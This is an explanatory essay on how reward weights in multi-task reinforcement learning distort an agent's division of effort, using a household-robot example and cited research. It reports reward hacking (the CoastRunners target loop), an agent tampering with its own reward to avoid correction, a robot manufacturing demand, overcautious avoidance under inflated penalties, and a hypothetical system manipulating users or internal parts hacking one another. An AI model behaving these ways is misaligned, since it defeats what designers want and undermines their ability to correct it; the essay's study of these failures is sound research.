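# Reward weighting and incentive distortion in agents with multiple tasks

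## Tasks, rewards and what counts as a distorted incentive

Reinforcement learning builds a decision-making program, called an agent, by scoring its actions with numbers, called rewards, and adjusting it to earn more reward. Many agents have more than one task, and each task needs its own score. Reward weighting is the choice of how much each score counts when the designer adds them into a single reward. This choice strongly influences how the agent divides its time among the tasks, and the incentive is distorted if that division differs from the one the designer wanted.

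A household robot has eight hours a day to divide between two tasks, and it can switch between them on the hour. It earns 1 point for each hour of tidying, 3 for each hour of cooking, and nothing for anything else. A full day of cooking earns 24 points, a full day of tidying earns 8, and an even split earns 16, so a robot that maximises points will cook all day. Whether that is a fault depends on what the household wants, which we can't infer from the points alone.

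### The robot's day in the terms of the field

The robot example can be described in the standard vocabulary used in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024). The robot is the agent and the house is its environment. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, such as "tidy until noon, then cook". The reward is the number it receives after each step, here each hour. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, here one working day. The return is the total reward over the episode. Because luck affects how a day goes, the agent aims for the highest expected return, which is the average return over the ways the day might go.

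A designer can also make later rewards count for less. A reward k steps ahead is then multiplied by γ^k in the return, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an hour of cooking is worth 3 points if it comes first and about 1.4 if it comes last. Discounting therefore makes the order of work matter. A robot that splits its day evenly between cooking and tidying gets 12.6 points if it cooks first and 10.2 if it tidies first. Without discounting, it gets 16 either way. Murphy interprets γ as an assumption that the interaction will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ. He allows γ = 1 for an episode of known length, and since the robot's day always lasts eight hours, its points count in full from here on.

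### One number from several scores

Let R₁ be 1 for an hour of tidying and 0 otherwise, and let R₂ do the same for cooking. The robot's reward is then

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3.

Designers commonly build rewards this way. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual routine, in which designers assign a number to each event, add the numbers up, train the agent, watch it, and change the numbers if its behaviour is unsatisfactory. One of its examples is a reservoir with a positive reward for power output, a negative one for every step of unmet irrigation demand and a large penalty for a flood. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of sum as common practice in training language models. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls it the dominant practical workaround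 for the fact that, in general, no single policy maximises every reward at once. However, some preferences cannot be expressed as a weighted sum.

For an agent that always picks the best policy, only the ratio between the weights matters. If the designer multiplies the whole reward by a positive number c, the expected return of every policy π goes from J(π) to cJ(π). Since c is positive, the order of the policies doesn't change, and the best policy is still the best. With c = 10, the robot's three plans bring 240, 160 and 80 points, and it cooks all day as before. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) gives the same proof, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists positive scaling among the changes to a reward that preserve its optimal policies.

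Multiplying rewards by a constant leaves the agent's incentives unchanged only if the constant applies to every reward and penalty. A designer who multiplies the task points by ten but forgets a penalty makes that penalty a tenth as heavy relative to the tasks. Adding a constant to each hour's reward is harmless only if the agent cannot change how long the episode lasts.

The scale of a reward does matter to an agent that sometimes takes the second-best action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula for one such agent, the Boltzmann-rational policy. It takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's value minus the best action's value and β sets how strictly the agent follows the reward. An hour of tidying falls 2 points short of an hour of cooking,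 so with β = 1 the robot cooks in 88% of its hours. If the reward is multiplied by ten, the robot practically always cooks, and if it is divided by ten, the figure drops to 55%. Some training methods use a similar formula to make agents explore, so the scale of a reward can affect what an agent learns even when it doesn't change the best policy.

### A benchmark for distortion

Two hypothetical households have the same robot with the same reward. The first runs a catering business from its kitchen, and an hour of cooking really is worth three hours of tidying to it, however much food there already is. This household would choose eight hours of cooking, so the lopsided division of time is not a distortion.

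In the second household, three hours of cooking feed everybody, and any food cooked after that is thrown away. Each of the first three hours of cooking is worth 3 points, and later hours are worth nothing. Tidying is worth 1 point an hour all day.

| The robot's day | Points from the reward | Value to the second household |
|---|---|---|
| Cook 8 hours | 24 | 9 |
| Cook 4, tidy 4 | 16 | 13 |
| Cook 3, tidy 5 | 14 | 14 |
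| Tidy 8 hours | 8 | 8 |

This household would choose three hours of cooking and five of tidying. The reward leads the robot to cook for eight hours, so the household loses 5 points of value a day. Incentive distortion is the gap between how the reward leads an agent to divide its effort and how the designer wants it divided. Without the right-hand column, we could say only that the robot prefers cooking, not that its day is distorted.

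*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward and a true reward a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the expected return on the proxy and lowers it on the true reward. Its example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen shows that wrong weights are sometimes harmless. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each, no choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is truly worse. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning the attic and bedroom beats cleaning the kitchen by 2 to 1 on the proxy, but its true value is 2.5 against 3. An error in the weights therefore does damage only if it reverses a comparison between things the agent can do. Skalse and colleagues also prove that such reversals are very hard to rule out. If the agent may mix its actions at random in any proportion,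 the only unhackable pairs are those that rank all policies identically and those in which one reward is constant.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also judges rewards by ranking, and defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the order of preference under the true objective. It also defines the proxy gap as true reward minus proxy reward. For the second household's day of cooking, the gap is 9 − 24 = −15. I would not read much into this number by itself, because if the designer doubled the reward, the gap would become −39 but the robot would behave the same way.

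*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more lenient standard, under which reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving for a car. Suppose the second household's previous robot cooked for four hours and tidied for four, producing 13 points of value. The new robot produces only 9, so it is hacking its reward. If the previous robot only ever tidied, it produced 8 points, and the new one passes even though it still wastes five hours a day. Measuring against the designer's own best choice catches both cases, but somebody has to work out what that choice would be, which is often hard.

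### Three sources of distortion

**The weights don't match what the designer values.** The second household's weight of 3 is right for the first three hours of cooking and far too high after that. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a common cause in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it. The household wanted to be fed, but it rewarded time spent cooking, which is only a means to that.

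In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) use "misweighting" for a proxy that contains the same goals as the true reward but gives them different relative importance. They trained agents on nine faulty rewards across four simulated settings: road traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. Four of the nine were misweightings, and the summary of results lists one of them, too small a penalty for changing lanes, as lowering the true reward. The summary may slightly understate the harm, because it lists the underweighting of smooth movement in the Atari game as harmless. In a separate test on that game, longer training on a reward that underweighted smoothness lowered the true reward after an initial rise.

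**The weights are right, but the agent can gain by influencing the situation.** Suppose the second household corrects its mistake and rewards cooking only when the fridge is empty, when a meal is worth the reward. The robot can then earn another reward by throwing out the leftovers at noon and cooking again in the afternoon. The reward for each meal is still correct, but the household loses because the robot created the need for the meal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for such motives. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes.

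They focus on the extreme case, in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. In their running example, an agent pushes objects around a grid, earning a point for each diamond in a goal area and losing one for each rock there. In one hypothetical version, the agent is supposed to learn whether its user wants rocks or diamonds, but finds that it can collect more reward by altering its own reward function and avoiding correction.

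**Learning fails to find what the reward favours.** *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that training can go wrong even with a perfectly specified reward. In a much-cited case, retold in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an agent in a video game earned its reward only by collecting a coin. During training the coin usually sat at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

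When several rewards are added together, the difficulty of each task can matter more than its weight. Liu and colleagues report that if one objective is much easier than the others, a language model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports that when language models were trained to write process models (formal descriptions of a workflow), extra weight on one aspect of quality did not reliably improve that aspect. One of the language models, Qwen2.5, moved towards better pragmatic quality (roughly, how easy the result is to understand) and worse syntax under every weighting, including those meant to have the opposite effect.

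A designer can often tell these sources apart by working out the best policy under the reward and comparing it with what the trained agent does. If the best policy is wrong even when the agent can't influence which tasks come up, the weights are the cause. If it is wrong only when the agent can influence them, that opportunity is the cause. If the best policy is what the designer wanted but the trained agent does something else, learning has failed, and new weights may well not help. A real system can have more than one of these problems at once.

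### Rare penalties, avoidance and excess avoidance

A rare penalty is a large negative reward attached to an event that seldom happens, such as the reservoir's flood. For the robot, the event is a kitchen fire. We assume that a fire breaks out once in every 1,000 hours of cooking, that the robot cannot make cooking safer, and that tidying carries no risk. Avoidance means lowering the chance of the penalty by giving up the activity in which it can occur, which for the robot is cooking.

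An agent is right to avoid a task that is not worth its true risk. Suppose that in the catering household, where every hour of cooking is worth 3 points, a fire would do damage worth 5,000 points, and the designer sets the penalty at 5,000. Each hour of cooking then carries an expected loss of 5 points, so it is worth −2 on balance, compared with +1 for tidying. The robot therefore tidies all day, which is what the household would have told it to do.

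Now suppose that a fire would do damage worth only 500 points. The expected loss from cooking is then half a point an hour, which leaves cooking worth 2.5 points an hour. The household would like the robot to cook all day, which is worth 20 points against 8 for tidying. But a cautious designer leaves the penalty at 5,000, so the robot still tidies all day and the household loses 12 points of expected value every day. This is excess avoidance, meaning avoidance beyond what the designer's true valuation of the harm would justify. This robot behaves just like the one in the earlier case, so an observer would have to know how much damage a fire would do to tell which of them is overcautious.

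An agent can avoid penalties by doing nothing, even when they are not rare. *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2018) describes an agent penalised for time spent, for accelerating backwards and for accelerating forwards. Under three of the six sets of weights, the agent learned to choose the null action every time, which avoided both acceleration penalties. All three sets gave time a weight of zero, so the weights were at fault for making inaction the best policy.

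Learning alone can also produce something close to excess avoidance. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a grid world where they gained 1 point for collecting an apple and lost 1 for colliding with a monster. Shields earned nothing, but a monster's collision with a shielded agent destroyed both the monster and the shield. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples, long after the shields had any use. It never gave up apples entirely, so this is not avoidance in the strict sense, but it kept protecting itself against a danger that was gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost identically to one trained on the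 full 200 steps.

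## How reward weights set priorities between tasks

Weights of 3 for cooking and 1 for tidying set only the reward for each task, so they don't necessarily make a robot treat cooking as three times as important. How the robot divides its day also depends on whether the eighth hour of a task earns as much reward as the first, and on how long each reward takes to earn.

### The same weights with linear and diminishing returns

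Let c be the hours of cooking, so that 8 − c hours remain for tidying, and let w_c and w_t be the two weights. If every hour of a task pays the same, the day earns

w_c·c + w_t·(8 − c) = 8w_t + (w_c − w_t)·c.

Moving an hour from tidying to cooking changes the total by w_c − w_t, however many hours the robot has already moved. If that difference is positive, the robot earns the most by cooking all day. It does so at weights of 3 to 1, and also at 1.01 to 1, where cooking all day earns 8.08 points and tidying all day earns 8. At 0.99 to 1 it tidies all day. At 1 to 1 every division of the day earns 8 points, so the reward doesn't favor any of them. No choice of weights makes six hours of cooking and two of tidying the single best division.

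Now suppose that returns diminish, so that c hours of cooking earn w_c√c in total and t hours of tidying earn w_t√t. With a weight of 3, the first hour of cooking pays 3 points, the second 1.24 and the third 0.95. Suppose also that the robot may switch tasks at any minute. At the best division, one more minute of cooking must earn as much as one more minute of tidying, since otherwise the robot could gain by moving a minute across. The total w√h grows at a rate of w/(2√h), so the best division satisfies

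w_c/(2√c) = w_t/(2√t), and therefore c/t = (w_c/w_t)².

The robot earns the most points when it divides its time in proportion to the squares of the weights. With weights of 3 to 1, it spends 7.2 hours cooking and 0.8 hours tidying, a ratio of 9 to 1. It earns 8.94 points this way, compared with 8.49 for cooking all day and 8 for an even split. If it can switch tasks only on the hour, its best split is seven hours of cooking and one of tidying, which loses less than a hundredth of a point.

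If the total instead grows as h^a, with a between 0 and 1, the same argument gives c/t = (w_c/w_t)^(1/(1−a)). For a = 0.9 the exponent is 10, so when returns are almost linear, even a modest difference in weights moves most of the time to the task with the higher weight. If the total grows as the logarithm of the hours, the agent divides its time in exact proportion to the weights. The table gives the hours of cooking in an eight-hour day.

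| Weights, cooking to tidying | Linear | Hours to the power 0.9 | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 to 1 | 8 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 8 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 3 to 1 | 8 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 6.0 |

A designer who wants an agent to spend six hours cooking and two tidying needs to weight cooking over tidying by 3 to 1 if returns are logarithmic in time, and by about 1.73 to 1 if they grow with the square root of time.

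### Reward rates

So far the robot has earned points by the hour, but many reward functions give points on completion instead. The task with the largest reward may then not get the most time. Suppose a banquet earns 10 points and takes five hours, while a simple meal earns 3 points and takes one hour. The banquet earns 2 points an hour and the meal earns 3, so if demand for both is unlimited, the robot spends an eight-hour day cooking eight simple meals for 24 points. A day that includes a banquet earns at most 19. The designer would have to raise the banquet's reward to 15 points to match the simple meal's hourly rate.

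Two more things affect how fast a task pays. It may fail, and the robot may have to wait for the next chance to do it. If a task succeeds with probability p, pays w points, takes T hours and comes up after an average idle wait of D hours, then

reward rate = p·w/(T + D).

| Task | Points | Chance of success | Hours of work | Hours of waiting | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banquet | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.0 |
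| Simple meal | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Simple meal, spoiled half the time | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Simple meal, rarely ordered | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |

The 3-point meal ranks above the banquet in one kitchen and below it in two others, although the weights are the same in all three. Waiting reduces the robot's hourly reward less if it can do other work in the meantime. A robot that tidies between the rare orders earns 5 points in three hours, or 1.67 an hour, which is still less than the banquet's hourly rate.

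Ranking tasks by their rates works when time is short and the task with the higher rate doesn't run out. If the household wants only two simple meals a day, the robot cooks both, then the banquet, and tidies for the last hour, so only some tidying is crowded out. The ranking can also fail near the end of a day. With five hours left and one simple meal to cook, cooking it and then tidying for four hours brings 7 points, while the banquet brings 10.

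OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of an agent favouring a high reward rate over the intended task. The agent was trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course and does not directly reward progress towards the finish, though most people would take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect this informal goal, and had put the game into an internal benchmark for racing.

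In a boat-racing game, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. Hitting targets on the way to the finish also earned points, but in the lagoon the agent could hit the same three repeatedly without travelling along the course to reach more. Raising the points for every target would not have changed this behavior. The designers suggested learning from human demonstrations or adding some human feedback, either of which would add information missing from the score.

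### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can produce

A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan does better on one task without doing worse on another. Every sensible compromise is Pareto optimal, so one test of a weighted sum is whether a designer can reach every Pareto optimal plan by adjusting the weights. The answer depends on whether the agent may randomise.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mine owner with three sites. One yields only the first mineral, another only the second, and the third yields both but less in total. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it serves clients with different interests, but no pair of mineral prices makes it the highest-earning site. In another of the survey's examples, three actions pay (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. If the weights are positive and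 sum to 1, the balanced action always scores 1, while the better of the other two scores at least 1.5. An agent that must always take the same action has three Pareto-optimal policies, but weights can select only two of them.

An agent that tosses a fair coin between the two one-sided actions earns (1.5, 1.5) on average. This beats the balanced action's (1, 1) on both tasks, so the balanced action is no longer Pareto optimal once the agent may randomise. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that, with randomisation, the policies that are best under some set of positive weights are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones. Without randomisation, there can be Pareto-optimal policies that are not best under any weights.

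Weights that allow a compromise between tasks may still not make the agent choose it. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, two actions give rewards of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). At equal weights, every random mixture of the two scores 0.5, and at any other weights the agent takes the same action every time. Similarly, in the robot's linear day, four hours of each task is a best plan at equal weights, but so is every other way to divide a full day of work.

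Qiu and colleagues recommend a different rule, Tchebycheff scalarisation. For each task, it multiplies the task's weight by the agent's shortfall from the best result it could achieve on that task alone. It then minimises the largest of these products. The robot has eight hours to divide between cooking and tidying, so its shortfall on each task equals the hours it spends on the other. With weights of 3 for cooking and 1 for tidying, the rule makes three times the hours of tidying equal the hours of cooking. The robot therefore cooks for six hours and tidies for two, which divides the day in the same ratio as the weights.

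The drawback of the new rule is that the total score is no longer the sum of the scores for each step. Roijers and colleagues give an example with a target of (3, 3) and two steps that give rewards of (0, 3) and (3, 0). Together, the rewards match the target exactly and score 0. Scored separately, each falls short and gets −1.515, for a total of −3.03. Standard learning methods rely on the total being the sum of its steps, so they can't use the new rule without changes.

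A random mixture can also meet a designer's target on average but miss it every day. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that for K objectives, a mixture of at most K deterministic policies is enough to optimise any goal that improves whenever one objective does, so two policies are enough for two tasks. The second household wants three hours of cooking and five of tidying. A robot that cooks all day with probability 3/8 and otherwise tidies all day achieves that division on average, but the average value of its days is 8.4, compared with 14 for a robot that keeps to the division every day. Roijers and colleagues add that randomising may be unethical where the policy decides a patient's treatment.

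### What a single reward can express

Some goals are not weighted sums. A designer might want the robot to put cooking strictly first, so that tidying only breaks ties, or to improve whichever task is doing worst. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study when a single reward can express such a goal. They consider the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, and count it as expressing a goal if it ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does. They prove that a goal over several rewards can be expressed this way only if it amounts to a weighted sum of them.

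A policy's expected return is the sum, over all situations and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that situation (with later occurrences discounted) times the reward for doing so. It is therefore linear in those frequencies. Suppose that a single reward reproduces the goal. The goal depends only on the returns on the separate tasks, so the return under the single reward cannot change while the task returns stay fixed. Since all these returns are linear in the same frequencies, the return under the single reward must be a weighted sum of the task returns, plus a constant. Skalse and Abate compare the result to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem in welfare economics, under which a group's utility must be a linear combination of its members' utilities.

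A weighted sum cannot reproduce strict priority between tasks unless their rewards are trivial, equivalent or opposite. Suppose cooking has a weight of 1,000 and tidying a weight of 1. Strict priority for cooking ranks a day with four hours of cooking and four of idleness above a day with 3.999 hours of cooking and 4.001 of tidying. The weighted sum ranks them the other way, giving the first day 4,000 points and the second about 4,003. A higher cooking weight would correct this comparison, but the sum would still misrank a day that sacrificed even less cooking for the same amount of tidying.

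Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trace the failure to an axiom of utility theory called continuity. Given a good day, a slightly less good day and a disaster, continuity requires some gamble between the good day and the disaster to be exactly as attractive as the slightly less good day. If safety comes strictly first, no such gamble exists, because any chance of disaster makes the gamble worse than the slightly less good day, and without that chance it is simply the good day, which is better. If the other axioms hold but continuity doesn't, preferences can still be represented by a list of numbers that the agent compares entry by entry. In one of their examples, an agent compares routes by safety first, and by reward only when they are equally safe.

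"Improve the worst task" fails too, unless one task scores lowest under every policy. Under this goal, the robot should spend four hours on each task. But an even split scores 4w_c + 4w_t, which is the average of the scores for cooking all day and tidying all day, so it can never exceed both. The right choice may also depend on the past. Roijers and colleagues describe an agent that must choose between receiving (4, 4) and (0, 5), where only the smaller of its two totals counts. If it has already collected (3, 3), it should take (4, 4), for a minimum of 7. If it has collected (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), for a minimum of 5. A reward function that depends only on the present situation scores each option the same way in both cases.

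How much these results matter depends on whether the reward must rank all policies correctly. If the designer only wants one particular deterministic policy to come out best, a suitable reward always exists. It gives 0 for the action that policy would take and −1 for any other, so the designer has to know the right policy in advance. Skalse and Abate argue that the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. This seems right for a robot in a real house, but less important for an eight-hour timetable, where a computer can check every option.

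The results also assume that what the agent's situation includes is fixed. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no reward can yield the square root of another reward's return over every possible course of events. The square-root day is an exception that works only if the robot's situation records how long it has cooked, so that each further hour can earn less reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge such exceptions in particular environments but object that the designer must know the environment in detail and that the reward may fail in another one. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also accepts that a designer can build weights that shift with circumstances into the agent's state.

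Designers can also use weights to approximate strict priority. If the robot works in whole hours and never randomises, any cooking weight above 8 ranks all its timetables correctly, because one hour of cooking then outweighs the most tidying possible in a day. The designer has to know that maximum beforehand, a condition that Skalse and Abate attach to such approximations in general. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids weights. Its algorithms aim for policies within a set tolerance of the best result on the most important reward and, among those, policies close to the best on the next.

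Expressing a priority rule as a single reward can reverse the priorities. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains language models to produce scientific ideas, and marks each idea 0 or 1 on five primary items, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. Under the published formula, an idea that meets at least four primary items gets one point for each primary item it meets. Any other idea gets one point for each item it meets, primary or secondary. An idea that meets three primary and four secondary items therefore scores 7, while one that meets all nine scores 5. If the training code follows the printed formula, a model whose ideas meet all nine items could raise its reward by failing two primary ones.

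### When going all one way is right

A lopsided day is not necessarily a mistake. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that extreme behaviour can be what a designer should want. "Goodharting" refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. In his example, a robot moves along a row of squares and does not know whether it should spend its time on the left square or the right one. It gives the left a probability of 50.1 percent and the right 49.9, and it cannot learn more. Its expected reward is the sum of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities, so it goes left and stays there forever.

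Armstrong argues that ignoring a possibility of 49.9 percent is less reckless than it looks. Someone who cared only about the right square would have agreed beforehand to a policy of committing to the more probable square, provided they thought either square was equally likely to be the more probable one. That policy gives them an even chance of getting every turn, while alternating gives them fewer turns on average because the robot wastes some on the square in between. They have reason to complain only once they learn that the left square is more probable.

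The argument depends on every turn on the correct square being worth the same. Armstrong thinks people fear extreme outcomes because their own values don't work this way, since twice as much friendship would not make up for having no fun. So he changes the example: after n turns on a square, the next turn there earns a reward of 1/(log n + 1). This reward declines slowly, falling to about an eighth after a thousand turns if the logarithm is natural. Even when future rewards are discounted, the best policy still returns to both squares infinitely often, whatever nonzero probabilities the robot started with.

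Squares that serve both goals also make the result less extreme. Suppose another square is worth 0.7 if the left-hand goal is the correct one and 0.5 if the other is. Its expected value is 0.60, against 0.50 for the left square, so the robot chooses the compromise. But if a square is worth 1.5 under the goal the robot thinks slightly more likely and −0.1 under the other, its expected value is 0.70, and the robot will choose it even though it harms the other goal. Armstrong concludes that small errors in the probabilities do little damage when the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes is rounded, but can move the outcome from one end of the set to the other when it is flat. This is the same contrast as between the robot's square-root day and its linear one.

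Armstrong's defence of extreme policies holds only if the agent averages over the possible rewards instead of betting on the most likely one, puts them on a common scale, and accounts for any diminishing returns. The true reward must also be among the candidates and must not be penalised for being complicated. Armstrong considers this penalty the hardest problem to rule out. One reader objected that the exact shape of diminishing returns may be hard to infer, and that candidates whose returns fall slowly would dominate the average. A reply under the post proposed rescaling those candidates. The example also rules out learning, so it is a poor guide for a robot that could ask the household what it wants.

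### When one signal has to do two jobs

In every case so far, an agent could at least in principle follow one reward without contradiction. *Reward Is Not Enough* (Byrnes, 2021) describes a case where a single reward seems to need to encourage conflicting behaviours. Someone designing the brain of a songbird that learns by reward would want the bird to get more reward the better it sings, so that it learns its song. But the bird also has to divide its time between practising and looking for food, and the worse it sings, the more it needs to practise. Rewarding good singing makes practice least attractive to the birds that need it most, but rewarding practice while the song is bad would give the bird a reason to keep singing badly.

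The household robot example shows when the conflict arises. Suppose the robot's first hour of cooking earns only half a point, and each hour of practice adds half a point to the next hour's reward, up to 3. Tidying still earns 1 point an hour. A robot that compares only the next hour's rewards will always tidy and never learn to cook. A robot that adds up the rewards over the whole eight-hour day will cook, because cooking earns 16.5 points and tidying earns 8. A single reward can therefore be enough for an agent that foresees its own improvement and takes it into account. Byrnes doubts that most birds can form the thought "I want to be able to sing well", and he asks what signal would work for a brain that can't.

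Byrnes considers several fixes and rejects them. Rewarding improvement instead of quality would discourage a bird that sings badly and learns slowly, even though it should keep practising. Rewarding the abstract wish to sing well would require a mechanism that can locate that idea in the bird's brain. Rewriting the bird's memories after each session, so that practice seemed more pleasant than it was, would probably have side effects. Giving up learning by reward would remove the conflict, but Byrnes thinks this kind of learning is too useful to abandon.

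Byrnes's solution is to send different signals to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the notes gets more reward for a better song, while the part that plans the bird's time gets more reward for practising when the song is poor. Drawing on a 2011 paper by Fee and Goldberg, he says evolution arrived at this arrangement. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* cites later findings that support separate signals in general, though not the songbird account in particular. These include dopamine neurons that respond to errors about particular features, and artificial agents with several competing "selves" that outperformed agents with one reward in complex, changing environments.

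Byrnes extends the idea to a hypothetical AI system that invents a better solar panel and also reports to its users. If one signal trains both activities, a system too eager for the invention may choose its words to manipulate people into helping. He would train the part that chooses words only for clear and honest communication, though he says he has no specific plan for doing so.

Separate signals create another problem, because the parts no longer work towards the same end. In the songbird, the part that plans the day gets more reward from practice while the song is poor, so it would gain if practice never succeeded. This is harmless as long as that part can't affect the notes. Byrnes warns that the parts of a more capable system might trick or hack one another. Early in training, the planning part would be too incompetent to undermine the others, and later it might understand and accept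 the system's design. In between is what he calls the "Fraught Valley", when the planner can interfere but does not yet accept the design. He proposes to narrow this valley by making interference harder and instilling good motives earlier, and describes the prospect as "a terrifying awful mess".

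## Tasks that are measured badly or not at all

The household can count the hours its robot spends cooking, but it may have no good way to score how tidy the house is. In that case, its reward function can reward only cooking, even though the household cares about both tasks. Economists studied this problem in wage contracts long before it came up in reward functions. Much of the later work on AI starts from the model in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991).

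### An employee with two tasks

Suppose the household employs a human housekeeper instead of a robot. She puts effort t₁ into cooking and t₂ into tidying. The household gains B(t₁, t₂) from her work, and she bears a private cost C(t₁, t₂), such as fatigue. The household can't see her effort, only a noisy measure of each task, xᵢ = tᵢ + εᵢ, where the errors are independent, average zero and have variance σᵢ². Her pay is linear in the measures:

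pay = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + β.

Here α₁ and α₂ are rates of pay for measured work, and β is a fixed wage. The housekeeper also dislikes risk, to a degree r. If the errors follow a normal distribution and her risk aversion takes the form that Holmstrom and Milgrom assume, the job is worth this much to her:

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²).

The last term is the cost of noise. Higher rates make her income depend more on luck, and the household has to compensate her for that. The fixed wage only moves money between the two sides, so the best contract maximises B − C minus the cost of noise. But the household can't choose her effort directly. She works harder at each task until αᵢ = Cᵢ, where αᵢ is the rate of pay for task i and Cᵢ is the marginal cost of effort on it.

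Now suppose nobody can measure tidying, so α₂ = 0. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value of a little more effort on each task. Let C₁₁ and C₂₂ be the rates at which each task's marginal cost rises with effort on that task, and let C₁₂ be the amount by which a unit of cooking raises the marginal cost of tidying. C₁₂ is positive if the tasks compete for her energy and negative if one makes the other easier. Provided she does some of each task, the best rate for cooking is

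α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

We can check the formula by working out the value and cost of one more small unit of cooking. Since tidying is unpaid, she keeps its marginal cost at zero, so her tidying changes by −C₁₂/C₂₂ units. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra cooking minus the value of the tidying she gives up for it. To get the extra unit of cooking, the household must raise the rate by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, which increases the cost of noise by rσ₁²α₁ times that amount. Her effort cost also rises by α₁. Setting the numerator equal to the sum of these two costs and solving for α₁ gives the formula.

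The table shows the best rate when cooking is worth 3 per unit of effort, tidying is worth 1, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1.

| How the tasks interact | C₁₂ | Best rate without noise | Best rate with rσ₁² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each makes the other easier | −0.5 | 3.5 | 2.00 |
| Independent | 0 | 3.0 | 1.50 |
| Compete | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.43 |
| Compete strongly | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.76 |

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that competition between the tasks lowers the best rate for the measured one. This always holds without noise, but with noise there are exceptions, such as the last row, where the best rate is higher than for independent tasks. When the tasks compete strongly, even a small rise in the rate for cooking shifts a lot of effort to cooking, so the household gets each unit of it with less risk to her.

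The best rate can be negative. If C₁₂ is 0.5 and tidying is worth more than 6 per unit, the household would gain by charging her for cooking. But if she can make her cooking look worse without any effort, she would just do that in response to a negative rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the best rate may then be zero, even when the measure of cooking is perfect.

### When no bonus beats a large one

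Suppose an hour of cooking tires the housekeeper as much as an hour of tidying, so that how tired she gets depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. She will then do some of each only if α₁ = α₂, and otherwise she will do only the better-paid task. Similarly, a weight of 1.01 against 1 was enough to fill the robot's linear day with cooking. If the household can't pay for tidying, it will get some only if it pays nothing extra for cooking.

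Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an agent is happy to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and to divide the effort as asked, so a fixed wage still gets work done. In their example, a homeowner can measure a builder's speed but not the builder's care and courtesy. They assume that the job is worthless without any care. Any bonus for speed makes the builder put all effort into speed and none into care, which leaves the job worth nothing. A penalty for speed makes the builder neglect speed and work less overall. The fixed wage is therefore best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

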